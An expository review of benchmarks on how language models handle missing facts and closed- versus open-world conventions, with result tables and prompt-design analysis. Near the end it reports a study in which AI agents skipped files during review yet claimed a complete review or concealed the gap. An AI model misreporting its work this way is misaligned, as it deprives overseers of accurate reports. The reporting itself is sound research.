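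The team excluded items labelled "unknown" from their ProofWriter sample, citing "unclear entailment". They kept only true and false items from FOLIO, and every conclusion in their third source, PrOntoQA-OOD, is true. But the entailment in an unknown item is clear, since neither the statement nor its negation follows, and MATP labels individual steps "unknown" on that basis. The team more likely excluded these items because the system searches for a proof of the answer, and an unknown item has none.

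Leaving out unknown items makes sense for a study of proofs, but it means the test can't detect over-closure, because a model isn't penalized for treating every statement it can't prove as false. MATP's translations became less reliable as the prose became more natural. Vampire's result for the conclusion matched the answer key for 99% of the ProofWriter items that it could process, but for only 71% of those from FOLIO. A mismatch may come from a bad translation or an error in the key, and the system can't distinguish the two.

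## Telling the model how to treat missing facts

The prompt needs a rule for missing facts that matches the labelling program at every step. Without one, a model cannot reliably match the answer key. Some models do not follow even a clear rule, so a good test also measures whether the answers change when the rule changes.

### What the instruction has to contain

Belardinelli and colleagues print one of ClosureBench's prompts in full. It concerns a cloud service called Service F, which has passed its unit tests. Under the only rule, a service may deploy to production if it passed unit tests and has deployment approval. The prompt never mentions whether Service F has approval, so the rule doesn't apply, and the answer to "May Service F deploy?" depends on how the prompt treats missing facts. Here are the answers under each convention, with a second question added to show how the local rule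 differs from the closed one:

| Rule in the prompt | Kinds of fact declared complete | Service F may deploy | Service F has an incident note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open world | none | unknown | unknown |
| Closed world | all five in the vocabulary | false | false |
| Local | deployment approval, permission to deploy | false | unknown |

An instruction that produces these answers has to give the rule for missing facts and name the kinds of fact the rule covers, including the kind in the question itself. If the local version declared only deployment approval complete, Service F would count as unapproved, but whether it may deploy would be unknown, since the rule doesn't exclude other ways of getting permission.

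The instruction also has to give the order of the steps. Suppose Service G has passed its tests and has approval, but no line states that it may deploy. A model that starts by marking every unstated fact false will conclude that Service G may not deploy, but the deployment rule will then imply that it may. ClosureBench avoids this contradiction by instructing the model to apply all the rules first, then mark false only what is neither stated nor derivable.

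Finally, the instruction has to list the allowed answers and define each one. "Unknown" should mean that the record and the rule for missing facts together don't determine the answer. Without that definition, a model may answer "unknown" when its confidence is low.

A local instruction for Service F could read:

> Accept the facts below and apply the rules until they yield nothing new. If you have derived the statement, answer "true". If it is on the list of negative facts, answer "false". Otherwise it is missing. The record is complete for deployment approval and permission to deploy, so answer "false" if the missing statement is about either of these and "unknown" if it is about anything else.

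If the rules can also produce negative conclusions, the second check has to include those.

### Requiring the answer to change

ClosureBench presents each of 320 scenarios under all three conventions, keeping the facts, rules and question the same, which makes 960 items. In 192 scenarios the question is about a missing fact, so the right answer is "unknown" in the open version and "false" in the closed one. The other 128 scenarios are controls, in which the facts and rules settle the question, so the answer is the same under every convention.

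Switch accuracy is the share of scenarios that a model answers correctly under every rule tested. It is needed to detect a model that ignores the instruction and always treats missing facts as unknown, or always as false. The table also includes a model that follows the open and closed rules but treats the local rule as open.

| Items | Number | Always "unknown" | Always "false" | Reads local as open |
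|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, all three versions | 384 | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| Missing fact, open version | 192 | 192 | 0 | 192 |
| Missing fact, closed version | 192 | 0 | 192 | 192 |
| Missing fact, local version, kind declared complete | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Missing fact, local version, other kind | 96 | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Total right | 960 | 672 | 672 | 864 |
| Overall accuracy | | 70% | 70% | 90% |
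| Switch accuracy on the 192 scenarios | | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A model that doesn't use the instruction can thus get 70% of the items right, but it will get at least one item wrong in each of the 192 scenarios, because the open and closed versions need different answers.

Switch accuracy should exclude the controls. If it covered all 320 scenarios, a model that ignored the instruction would score 40% just by getting every control right. The controls are still useful in the test, because a model that fails them has a problem with the facts or rules themselves.

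### Failures under the local rule

Belardinelli and colleagues tested six model configurations three times each at temperature 0, the setting that makes output least variable. Overall accuracy ranged from 71.18% to 99.86%, and switch accuracy on the 192 scenarios ranged from 18.23% to 99.31%. The last two columns give accuracy on the local items about missing facts.

| Model | Overall | Switch accuracy | Kind declared complete ("false") | Other kind ("unknown") |
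|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |

Llama 4 Scout's overall score is barely above the 70% a model would get by ignoring the instruction. Mistral Medium fails more than a fifth of the scenarios in which the instruction matters, despite scoring 95.6%.

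About 41 of Mistral Medium's roughly 42 errors per run were on local items where the prompt had declared the relevant kind of fact complete. Its usual mistake on these items was to answer "unknown", which is under-closure. In the closed versions of the same scenarios, where everything was declared complete, it almost always treated the missing fact as false. So it could apply the rule, but often failed to when only part of the vocabulary was complete.

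Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout scored lower on the local items than they would have by ignoring the list of complete predicates. If a model answers "false" equally often in both groups, and "unknown" otherwise, its scores in the last two columns add up to 100%. Mistral Small's add up to 63% and Llama 4 Scout's to 57%. Something else in the items must have influenced their answers, but it can't be identified from the published averages.

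Overall accuracy can also hide how unstable a model is. When Belardinelli and colleagues reran the test at temperature 1, which makes output more varied, DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall accuracy fell by three points, while its switch accuracy fell from 77.4% to 61.1%.

### Actions, sources and updates

Three extensions of ClosureBench use the same scenarios to test decisions that depend on missing facts.

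In the first, Ask/Act, the model must approve a request if the statement is true, deny it if it is false, and ask for more information if it is unknown. It should refuse to let Service F deploy under the closed or local rule above, but ask whether Service F has approval under the open rule.

SourceScope splits the evidence between two sources, one complete for certain kinds of fact and the other partial. The model must answer, name the source it relied on, and classify the missing fact as open or closed.

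ClosureShift consists of 100 conversations with three turns each. In the first turn, no kind of fact is complete, so the answer is "unknown". In the second, every kind is complete, so the answer becomes "false". In the third, only some kinds are complete. In half of the conversations, these include the kind of fact in question, so the answer should stay "false"; in the other half they don't, so it should go back to "unknown".

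The error rates for the main mistakes were:

| Model | Asks when it should deny | Treats complete source as open | Treats partial source as complete | Wrongly returns to "unknown" in turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 23.4% | 28.6% | 0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 14.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.1% | 4.7% | 29.7% | 18.0% |
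| Mistral Small | 39.0% | 77.0% | 8.5% | 78.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.6% | 71.1% | 2.7% | 97.3% |

Most of these errors are again under-closure, but DeepSeek V4 Flash is an exception. It never treated an open kind of fact as closed on the basic local items, but it did so 29.7% of the time with two sources, where it rarely made the opposite mistake. Whether a model closes too much or too little can therefore depend on the format of the question, so test-builders shouldn't assume that a result from one format holds in another.

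SourceScope also shows why it can be useful to ask a model for more than the answer. Mistral Medium gave the right truth value on 91.6% of the items, but gave the correct truth value, source and treatment of the missing fact together on only 79.3%.

Llama 4 Scout got exactly half of the ClosureShift conversations fully right. A model that answered "unknown", "false", "unknown" every time would get the same score. To detect a model that repeats a fixed sequence like this, a test needs conversations in which the rule changes but the answer stays the same.

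These results come from short, templated English records, and the extensions don't involve real tools or databases. Belardinelli and colleagues tested only one wording of each rule. "This list names every approved service" might work better than a separate list of complete predicates, but we can't tell from their data. They also didn't test any of the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score, however, makes it unlikely that unclear items or wrong labels caused the other models' errors.

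### When a rule contains "not"

ClosureBench's rules have no "not" in their conditions. If a test's rules do, its instruction needs another line on how to treat missing facts in those conditions, because a missing fact may count as false inside a rule and still be unknown as an answer.

Suppose the rule were that a service may deploy if it passed unit tests and there is no evidence that it has an incident note. Service F has passed, and the record contains no incident note, so it may deploy. If "false" requires explicit negation, the answer to "Does Service F have an incident note?" is still "unknown". The two answers are consistent, but a model told only to treat missing facts as unknown might reasonably answer that the rule doesn't apply.

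In *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used this mixed convention in ASPBench. ASP stands for answer set programming, a kind of logic programming based on stable models. In their prompt, they explain that "not" in a condition means a lack of proof, and that a statement is false only if its explicit negation can be derived. In the English versions, they write "there is no evidence that" for negation as failure and "is explicitly false" for explicit negation. The wording is clumsy, but it separates two meanings that a plain "not" would merge.

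Ren and colleagues gave 14 models 1,000 questions of this type. "Unknown" was the right answer to 26.6% of them, but the models gave it 47.2% of the time, so at least 44% of their "unknown" answers were wrong. The models seldom confused true with false. Ren and colleagues attribute the excess to caution, arguing that models favor "unknown" over the risk of a flat contradiction.

Failed derivations could produce the same pattern. In their own case study, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-14B both answered "unknown" to a false item after failing to derive an intermediate atom. In a different task, which required a complete stable model, Qwen3-14B applied the open-world assumption even though the instructions called for negation as failure. It did not apply a rule with a "not" condition because, for an atom that nothing derives, "we can't assume it is true or false".

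A test-builder can separate these causes by including items that need equally long derivations but contain no "not". If a model gets those right and fails the others, the negation is probably the problem. In 2025, o3-mini could do the task well, with an F1 score of about 98% averaged over the three labels.

### Four readings of "not"

Even "not means that you can't prove it" is an incomplete instruction if the rules contain a loop through negation. In the earlier example, Ann goes if Ben doesn't, and Ben goes if Ann doesn't. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, built a benchmark called NAF-Bench to test whether models can follow a specified reading of such rules. It uses four:

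- Under the credulous reading, a statement holds if it is true in at least one stable model.
- Under the skeptical reading, it holds if it is true in every stable model.
- The well-founded semantics leaves a statement undefined if it depends on an unresolved loop.
- SLDNF, the search method behind the programming language Prolog, uses negation as finite failure, so it gives no answer in a loop.

If we add Cal and say that Ann goes if Ben doesn't, Ben goes if Cal doesn't, and Cal goes if Ann doesn't, there is no stable model at all. The four readings then give these answers:

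| Question | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | SLDNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any question whose "yes" involves no loop | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ann and Ben: does Ann go? | yes | no | undetermined | undetermined |
| Ann, Ben and Cal: does Ann go? | no | yes | undetermined | undetermined |
| Ann and Ben: does at least one go? | yes | yes | undetermined | undetermined |

The skeptical "yes" in the third row is correct only because there are no stable models, and so none in which Ann stays at home. Any other statement would be true in all of them for the same reason. Bao and colleagues also call SLDNF the closed-world reading, but SLDNF differs from Reiter's assumption, which would contradict the rules in the loops. "Use the closed-world assumption" would therefore be a poor instruction for these items.

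To verify the labels, the generator runs every program through three solvers. Clingo finds the stable models, a second solver computes the well-founded answer, and SWI-Prolog runs the SLDNF search. If the search hasn't finished after 2.5 seconds, the generator records a loop. A time limit can't ordinarily distinguish a loop from a slow search, but these programs are small and the generator puts the loops in them itself. It keeps a program only if all four answers match a row in the table, and discards programs with the same structure as one it has already kept.

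The main test has 30 programs for each row, written as abstract sentences of the form "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true". Bao and colleagues asked about each of the 120 programs five times, once under each reading and once without naming any. The choices were "definitely yes", "definitely no" and "cannot be determined". When the prompt named a reading, accuracy was:

| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | SLDNF |
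|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| Llama3-8B | 62% | 67% | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72% | 64% | 31% | 43% |
| Best fixed answer | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last row is calculated from the labels. Someone who always answered "yes" under the credulous and skeptical readings and "cannot be determined" under the other two, without reading the programs, would be right three times out of four. All three open models did worse than that on every reading. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes, so they would probably follow ClosureBench's simpler rules too.

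Two of the open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama3-8B, did much better on programs where all four readings agree. DeepSeek-R1 was right 81% of the time on those programs and 35% to 52% of the time on the other three kinds. Llama3-8B dropped from 78% to between 30% and 51%. Qwen2.5-coder showed no such drop, scoring 65% where the readings agree and 62% to 72% on the rest. Longer chains of rules had little effect on any of the three models.

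Some of the open models' right answers were lucky. On the 30 programs with no stable model, Llama3-8B gave the correct skeptical "yes" 25 times, but never explained that there was no stable model. It apparently followed the rules forward without noticing the loop. Under the credulous reading, where the right answer to the same programs is "no", it got two right. Qwen2.5-coder got 23 right under the skeptical reading and three under the credulous one. Testing a model under both readings exposes lucky answers without anyone inspecting its reasoning.

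The order of the rules should not affect any of these labels. Bao and colleagues wrote each program in four orders and found that the open models changed their answers on 54% to 67% of the items. o4-mini changed its answer on 15%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol on none.

### Explaining "undetermined"

In most of its errors, o4-mini correctly found that the atoms in a loop were undefined but then treated an atom that depended on them as false. Naming the well-founded semantics in the prompt wasn't enough to prevent this.

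Bao and colleagues tried a longer instruction on the three open models, using a separate set of 44 programs under the well-founded semantics. The model had to state the reading, work out the value of every atom, and then answer the question. Accuracy rose from 59% to 82% for Qwen2.5-coder, from 62% to 69% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 49% to 62% for Llama3-8B. These figures leave out replies with no recognisable answer. If they are counted as wrong, Llama3-8B stayed at 48%.

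Bao and colleagues describe this as a check before answering, but they also explain in their prompt that anything depending on an undefined atom is itself undefined unless it has other support. So the gain may come partly from defining the reading more fully. This gives test-builders a reason to write out what each label means and how it passes from one atom to the next, rather than rely on a technical name.

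The instruction should also state which of the allowed answers to choose for an undefined atom. When the right answer was "cannot be determined", DeepSeek-R1 concluded "undefined" in its reasoning 80% of the time but selected the matching option only 26% of the time. Sometimes it changed its conclusion, and sometimes it worded the conclusion in a way that the scoring program missed.

Having the model translate the rules into a logic program and leaving the rest to a solver raised accuracy to between 74% and 95%. But this tests whether the model can translate rules, so a test-builder who wants to know whether it can apply them still needs its direct answers.

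### Prompts that name no rule

When Bao and colleagues asked only for common-sense reasoning, without saying which reading to use, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave identical answers to all 120 programs. Both models answered "yes" if a program had at least one stable model and the statement was true in every stable model. Otherwise they answered "cannot be determined". This policy is sensible but matches none of the four answer keys. Their answers would score 50% against the credulous or skeptical key and 75% against the well-founded or SLDNF key. Both models scored 100% on all four keys when told which reading to use, so the lower scores would reflect the missing instruction rather than a lack of ability.

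Omitting the instruction can affect a model's answers even when all the readings agree. When the prompt named no reading, o4-mini answered "cannot be determined" for 18 of the 30 programs for which every reading gives "yes".

Loops through negation are rare in ordinary question-answering tests, but missing facts can lower scores just as much. On the 24 RuleTaker questions discussed earlier, a reasoner that makes no logical errors but uses the wrong convention for missing facts scores 50%, below the 58% scored by the lookup solver that ignores every rule.

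The answer options hint at the convention but don't always identify it. A choice between "true" and "false" suggests a closed world. Adding "unknown" rules out a fully closed world if the test-builder uses every option, but "unknown" occurs under both the open and the local conventions, so the model still can't tell which missing facts count as false.

Free-text answers can be just as sensitive to the instruction. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, gave models reference material that covered only parts of a question. It reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding a sentence that told the models to use only this material reduced these figures to 0% and 6%, but Llama also withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover. In *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), explicit task rules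 raised the accuracy of all three models tested but didn't consistently reduce both over-closure and under-closure.

If a test doesn't say how to treat missing facts, its user can compute the labels under each plausible convention and identify the items whose label changes. Scores on the other items are still meaningful, apart from occasional behaviour like o4-mini's. For the items whose label changes, the best fix is to add the rule and run the models again. If that isn't possible, the scores on those items belong in a separate row, alongside the convention used for the answer key.

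## Leaving the model to judge whether a source is complete

Most prompts that include a document don't specify how to treat facts missing from it. If a user pastes in a list of conference papers and asks whether any title contains a certain phrase, the model has to work out from the document whether the list is complete. In August 2026, *When Absence Is Evidence* introduced CROWN-QA, a benchmark that tests this judgement.

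One of its examples asks whether any paper at an invented conference, MLConf 2024, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval", across all tracks. The model sees the same titles each time, none of them containing the phrase. Only the description of the list changes:

| What the list is | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search, all tracks | unknown |
| Official index of titles, all tracks | no |
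| Official index of titles, main track only | unknown |

The main-track index is complete, but a paper in another track could still have the phrase in its title. The search results are less clear. If someone searched for the phrase itself, a matching title would probably have come near the top, so its absence would be good evidence that no such paper exists. But the search may have used other words, so "unknown" is still the right label in a strict test.

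### How the benchmark varies completeness

The larger part of CROWN-QA, called CROWN-Synth, has 2,500 pairs of short invented documents about academic records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules and conference proceedings. Both documents in a pair come with the same question and contain the same facts, but neither includes the fact the question asks about. One document is complete for everything the question covers, so the answer is "no". The other leaves the answer unknown, in half of the pairs because it is partial and in the other half because it has the wrong scope, like the main-track index.

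The documents indicate how complete they are in four ways:

- **Stated:** the text says something like "this is the complete list".
- **Paraphrased:** the text calls the list, for example, the official registry of all items of some kind.
- **Implied:** the type of source is the only clue. A "master index" that "lists these paper titles" counts as complete, and a "highlights digest" that lists the same titles counts as partial.
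- **Misleading:** the text prominently mentions a complete source without establishing that the list on display is complete.

CROWN-Real, the smaller part, has 533 sets of three documents. Of these sets, 266 use paper titles from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. In each, one document contains every title from two collections, another contains every title from only one of them, and the third contains some titles from both. The question covers both collections, so only the first document justifies answering "no".

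The other 267 sets use American drug labels. One question is whether the warnings section of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model receives either the whole section, one subsection, or the label's summary, which includes a notice that it doesn't contain everything a prescriber needs.

### Over-closure when the prompt gives no rule

Two rates show which way a model errs:

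- over-closure rate = P(model answers "no" | right answer is "unknown")
- under-closure rate = P(model answers "unknown" | right answer is "no")

The paired score is the share of pairs in which the model gets both documents right. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. With no rule in the prompt, the results on CROWN-Synth were:

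| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |

Gemma's paired score is below that of random guessing because it answered "no" to nearly everything. Its accuracy, averaged over the two labels, was 61.5%, which hides how little its answers depended on the description of the source.

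Even this prompt helps the model somewhat. It asks whether the "observed absence licenses a negative answer" and offers only two labels, one for a justified "no" and one for "unknown". The model can therefore tell that the fact is missing and that this may not settle the question. Someone who asks "Did any paper have this phrase in its title?" gives neither hint, so over-closure could be more common in ordinary use.

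Partial documents caused far more over-closure than documents with the wrong scope. These rates follow from the published results for each kind of pair:

| Model | Over-closure, partial pairs | Under-closure, partial pairs | Over-closure, wrong-scope pairs | Under-closure, wrong-scope pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.6% | 15.4% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.9% | 6.0% | 13.7% | 17.7% |
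| Gemma-4-12B | 97.9% | 0.0% | 54.1% | 1.8% |

On the wrong-scope pairs, Qwen and Haiku under-closed more often than they over-closed. A test's overall balance between the two errors therefore depends on how many documents of each kind it contains.

### What a rule and step-by-step reasoning can fix

In a second condition, the researchers added a rule. It tells the model to answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question, and "unknown" if the evidence is partial, ambiguous or complete only for something else. In a third, they also asked the model to reason step by step. The next table gives paired scores on the partial pairs, first with no rule and then with both additions:

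| How the text indicates completeness | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 45.4% → 94.9% | 38.0% → 100% | 3.8% → 99.4% |
| Paraphrased | 36.7% → 97.1% | 30.4% → 99.4% | 0% → 99.4% |
| Implied | 12.5% → 8.7% | 9.3% → 15.1% | 0% → 6.4% |
| Misleading | 17.3% → 33.3% | 26.6% → 75.6% | 4.5% → 61.5% |

*When Absence Is Evidence* concludes that prompting redistributes errors rather than removing them. That seems too pessimistic for documents that state their coverage, where the two additions removed nearly all the errors. The conclusion fits the implied items much better, because the models usually answered "no" to both documents when the type of source was the only clue. With no rule, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" for 24.7% of the implied-partial documents, Haiku for 13.1% and Gemma for none.

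The labels for the implied items can be disputed. They come from the program that generated the documents, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand. A master index that "lists these paper titles" could still contain others, particularly when it shows only three. But if the right answer for the master index were also "unknown", the models' over-closure would be even worse. "No" is hard to defend for a highlights digest, an activity feed or a briefing summary, and the models did badly on all three.

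If a test is meant to measure reasoning about completeness, rather than knowledge of what a "system of record" is, the document should state what it covers. Items where the document only implies its coverage are more useful for learning how a model will handle ordinary documents, and test-builders should report them in a separate row of the results.

### Moving errors from one kind to the other

The researchers tried seven prompts in all. In each cell below, the first figure is over-closure and the second under-closure, across all of CROWN-Synth:

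| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, "unknown" if uncertain | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, second look at the answer | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
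| Written coverage check | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Coverage check, step-by-step reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

Advising the models to answer "unknown" when uncertain halved Qwen's over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure, and its paired score fell from 60.0% to 56.6%. The same advice raised Gemma's paired score from 50.5% to 62.3%, because Gemma had been answering "no" far too often and had much less under-closure to begin with. The advice made little difference to Haiku.

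On the implied items, prompting made Qwen answer "no" less often but did not make it better at telling a complete document, such as a master index, from a partial one, such as a highlights digest. With no rule in the prompt, Qwen answered "no" for 86.5% of the complete documents and 75.3% of the partial ones. When the prompt gave the rule and asked Qwen to review its first answer, these figures fell to 53.8% and 42.3%. The gap was about 11 points in both cases. Accuracy on the partial documents rose from 24.7% to 57.7%, so a test that used only those documents would have wrongly suggested that Qwen's judgement had improved.

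All seven prompts also tell the model to use only the evidence provided. This instruction can't prevent over-closure, because a model can treat a partial list as complete without using any outside knowledge. Given a similar instruction, the models in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* still overstated their reference material, for example by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". Among the parts that the material covered, a stricter judging model found unsupported additions on 17% for Haiku and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of these additions were overstatements of this kind.

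### Where the errors first appear

For the written coverage check, the model writes three entries rather than choosing a label. The first describes the scope of the question, the second describes what the evidence covers and how completely, and the third states whether the evidence is complete for the question. A script compares the entries with the correct ones in that order and attributes each wrong answer to the first incorrect entry.

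The first error was most often in the description of the evidence. This was the case for 50.1% of Qwen's 858 wrong answers, 45.4% of Haiku's 606 and 72.0% of Gemma's 1,438. In about a quarter of each model's wrong answers, the first error was in the description of the question's scope. Both descriptions were correct in 25.5% of Qwen's wrong answers, 30.7% of Haiku's and only 1.3% of Gemma's.

These figures fit the poor results on implied completeness, since a model that describes a highlights digest as complete will naturally answer "no". But the analysis covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often a model described a source wrongly but still answered correctly. The description a model writes may also differ from what determined its answer.

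On partial documents with misleading mentions of a complete source, adding step-by-step reasoning to the coverage check lowered Qwen's accuracy by 29.8 points and Haiku's by 37.2, but raised Gemma's by 19.9. Longer reasoning may have given Qwen and Haiku more opportunity to treat the mention as a description of the list itself, though the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

### Real proceedings and drug labels

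On the conference proceedings in CROWN-Real, the share of correct answers was:

| Model and prompt | Both collections in full ("no") | One collection in full ("unknown") | Some titles from both ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no rule | 35.0% | 93.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen, rule | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen, rule and reasoning | 88.7% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Haiku, no rule | 62.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Haiku, rule | 99.2% | 32.7% | 3.0% |
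| Haiku, rule and reasoning | 100% | 98.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemma, no rule | 97.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, rule | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma, rule and reasoning | 100% | 93.6% | 3.4% |

Qwen mostly over-closed on the invented documents, but here it mostly under-closed. With the rule, it answered "unknown" to every question. The same rule made Haiku answer "no" more often for all three kinds of document. Test-builders therefore can't assume that a prompt tuned on one model will shift another model's answers in the same direction.

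Qwen always answers "unknown", which is the label for two-thirds of these items, so it would score 67% on ordinary accuracy. The researchers instead average the accuracy on each of the two labels, which gives Qwen 50%.

Incomplete selections of titles were again at least as hard as a single full collection, for every model and prompt. Qwen with the written coverage check did best, scoring 93.2%, 100% and 91.7% on the three kinds of document. With the same prompt, Haiku recognised 12.0% of the incomplete selections and Gemma recognised 1.9%.

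The drug labels were easier once the models had the rule and reasoned step by step. All three then correctly answered at least 94% of the questions about the whole section and every question about a single subsection. On the summaries, which are marked as incomplete, they scored between 85% and 100%. Stating a source's coverage explicitly therefore helps with real documents as well as invented ones.

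### Why ClosureBench found the opposite error

The most common error in ClosureBench was under-closure, which occurred in prompts that declared only some kinds of fact complete. Over-closure was less common in ClosureBench, possibly because its prompts state the coverage and the rule, whereas many CROWN-QA items leave the coverage implied. This difference would not explain why under-closure was so frequent. When CROWN-Synth's documents stated their coverage and the prompt supplied the rule and asked for reasoning, the models made few errors of either kind.

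The need to match a question to a limited scope is a more plausible explanation. ClosureBench's local rule and CROWN-QA's wrong-scope pairs both require this matching, and Qwen and Haiku under-closed more than they over-closed on the wrong-scope pairs. With the rule in the prompt, Haiku's under-closure rate on these pairs was 24.2% and its over-closure rate was 7.9%. The two benchmarks therefore disagree less than their overall figures suggest. Gemma, however, mostly over-closed on both kinds of pair.

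The labels may also contribute. ClosureBench offers "true", "false" and "unknown", and its prompts state that a listed negative fact makes a statement false, so a model might reserve "false" for such statements. But Mistral Medium 3.5 rarely had this trouble in the fully closed version, so the labels can't be the whole explanation.

The wording around the labels can still matter a great deal. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) had GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano fill in 17 fields about hospital patients from their discharge summaries. The allowed values were "yes", "no" for an explicit negation, and "not documented" if the summary was silent. Three prompts gave the same definitions in different words.

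Murin measured agreement among the three sets of answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median was about 0.7 for both models. Merging "no" with "not documented" removed most of the disagreement, so the prompts mainly affected how the models treated missing information. The study didn't measure which answers were right, but it shows that a larger model isn't necessarily more consistent in choosing between "no" and "not documented".

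Differences between the models are harder to assess, because no model was tested on both benchmarks. They are unlikely to explain everything, because Qwen's main error reversed between invented and real documents, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's reversed when Belardinelli and colleagues split the evidence between two sources. A direct test would give the same models the same documents and separately vary whether the coverage is stated or implied and whether the labels include "true".

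### What is known about leading models

The models tested in CROWN-QA are small, and there appear to be no published scores on either benchmark for the leading models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had perfect scores on NAF-Bench, so they would probably do well when the document states its coverage and the prompt states the rule. It is not known whether they would recognise that a digest of highlights is incomplete.

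The nearest evidence comes from a different task, file review. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, working as agents, to review sets of files that were well within the amount the models could read. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent didn't look at every file, even though a file counted as viewed if the agent saw just one distinctive line. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

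Claude Fable 5 missed files in 53 of its 100 runs and claimed a complete review in 39 of those. GPT-5.6 Sol missed files in 59 and claimed a complete review in 34. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that looked at every file.

An agent that misreports what it has read might still judge someone else's index correctly, so these results can't replace CROWN-QA scores. But they matter to test-builders because, if an agent compiled the source, its statement that the source is complete needs checking before anyone uses it to justify "no" in an answer key.

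### Noticing that something is missing

Suppose Dana was on last week's guest list for a dinner but is not on this week's. A model has to compare the lists to notice that her name is gone, then judge whether the new list is complete to decide whether she is still coming. CROWN-QA tests only the second step, because its prompts tell the model that the fact is absent. A model could therefore answer every question correctly by reading the description of the source and ignoring the source's contents.

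Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the first skill in *AbsenceBench*. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes, then showed models the original and shortened versions and asked them to list the missing lines. A short program can do this perfectly, but the best average F1 score among 14 models was 71.2%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Added lines were much easier to find than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems instead of deleting lines, three of the models scored nearly 99.5%. The same three scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% on the poems with deletions. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism, which lets a language model draw on relevant parts of its input, has nothing to attend to where a line is missing.

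To test this, they put a "missing line" marker at each gap, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. The result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where.

Llama 4 Maverick also shows that a model can have one of the two skills without the other. It reliably found fewer than half of the deletions in AbsenceBench but was nearly perfect on ClosureBench, where the records are only a few lines long.

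The 2025 scores are out of date for some of the material. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a page of collected results, lists two runs from May 2026 in which a Claude Sonnet model scored almost 99% on poems and 100% on number sequences. On the code changes, it scored 44.7% in one run and 23.4% in the other, which used a different procedure for turning the paper into test code.

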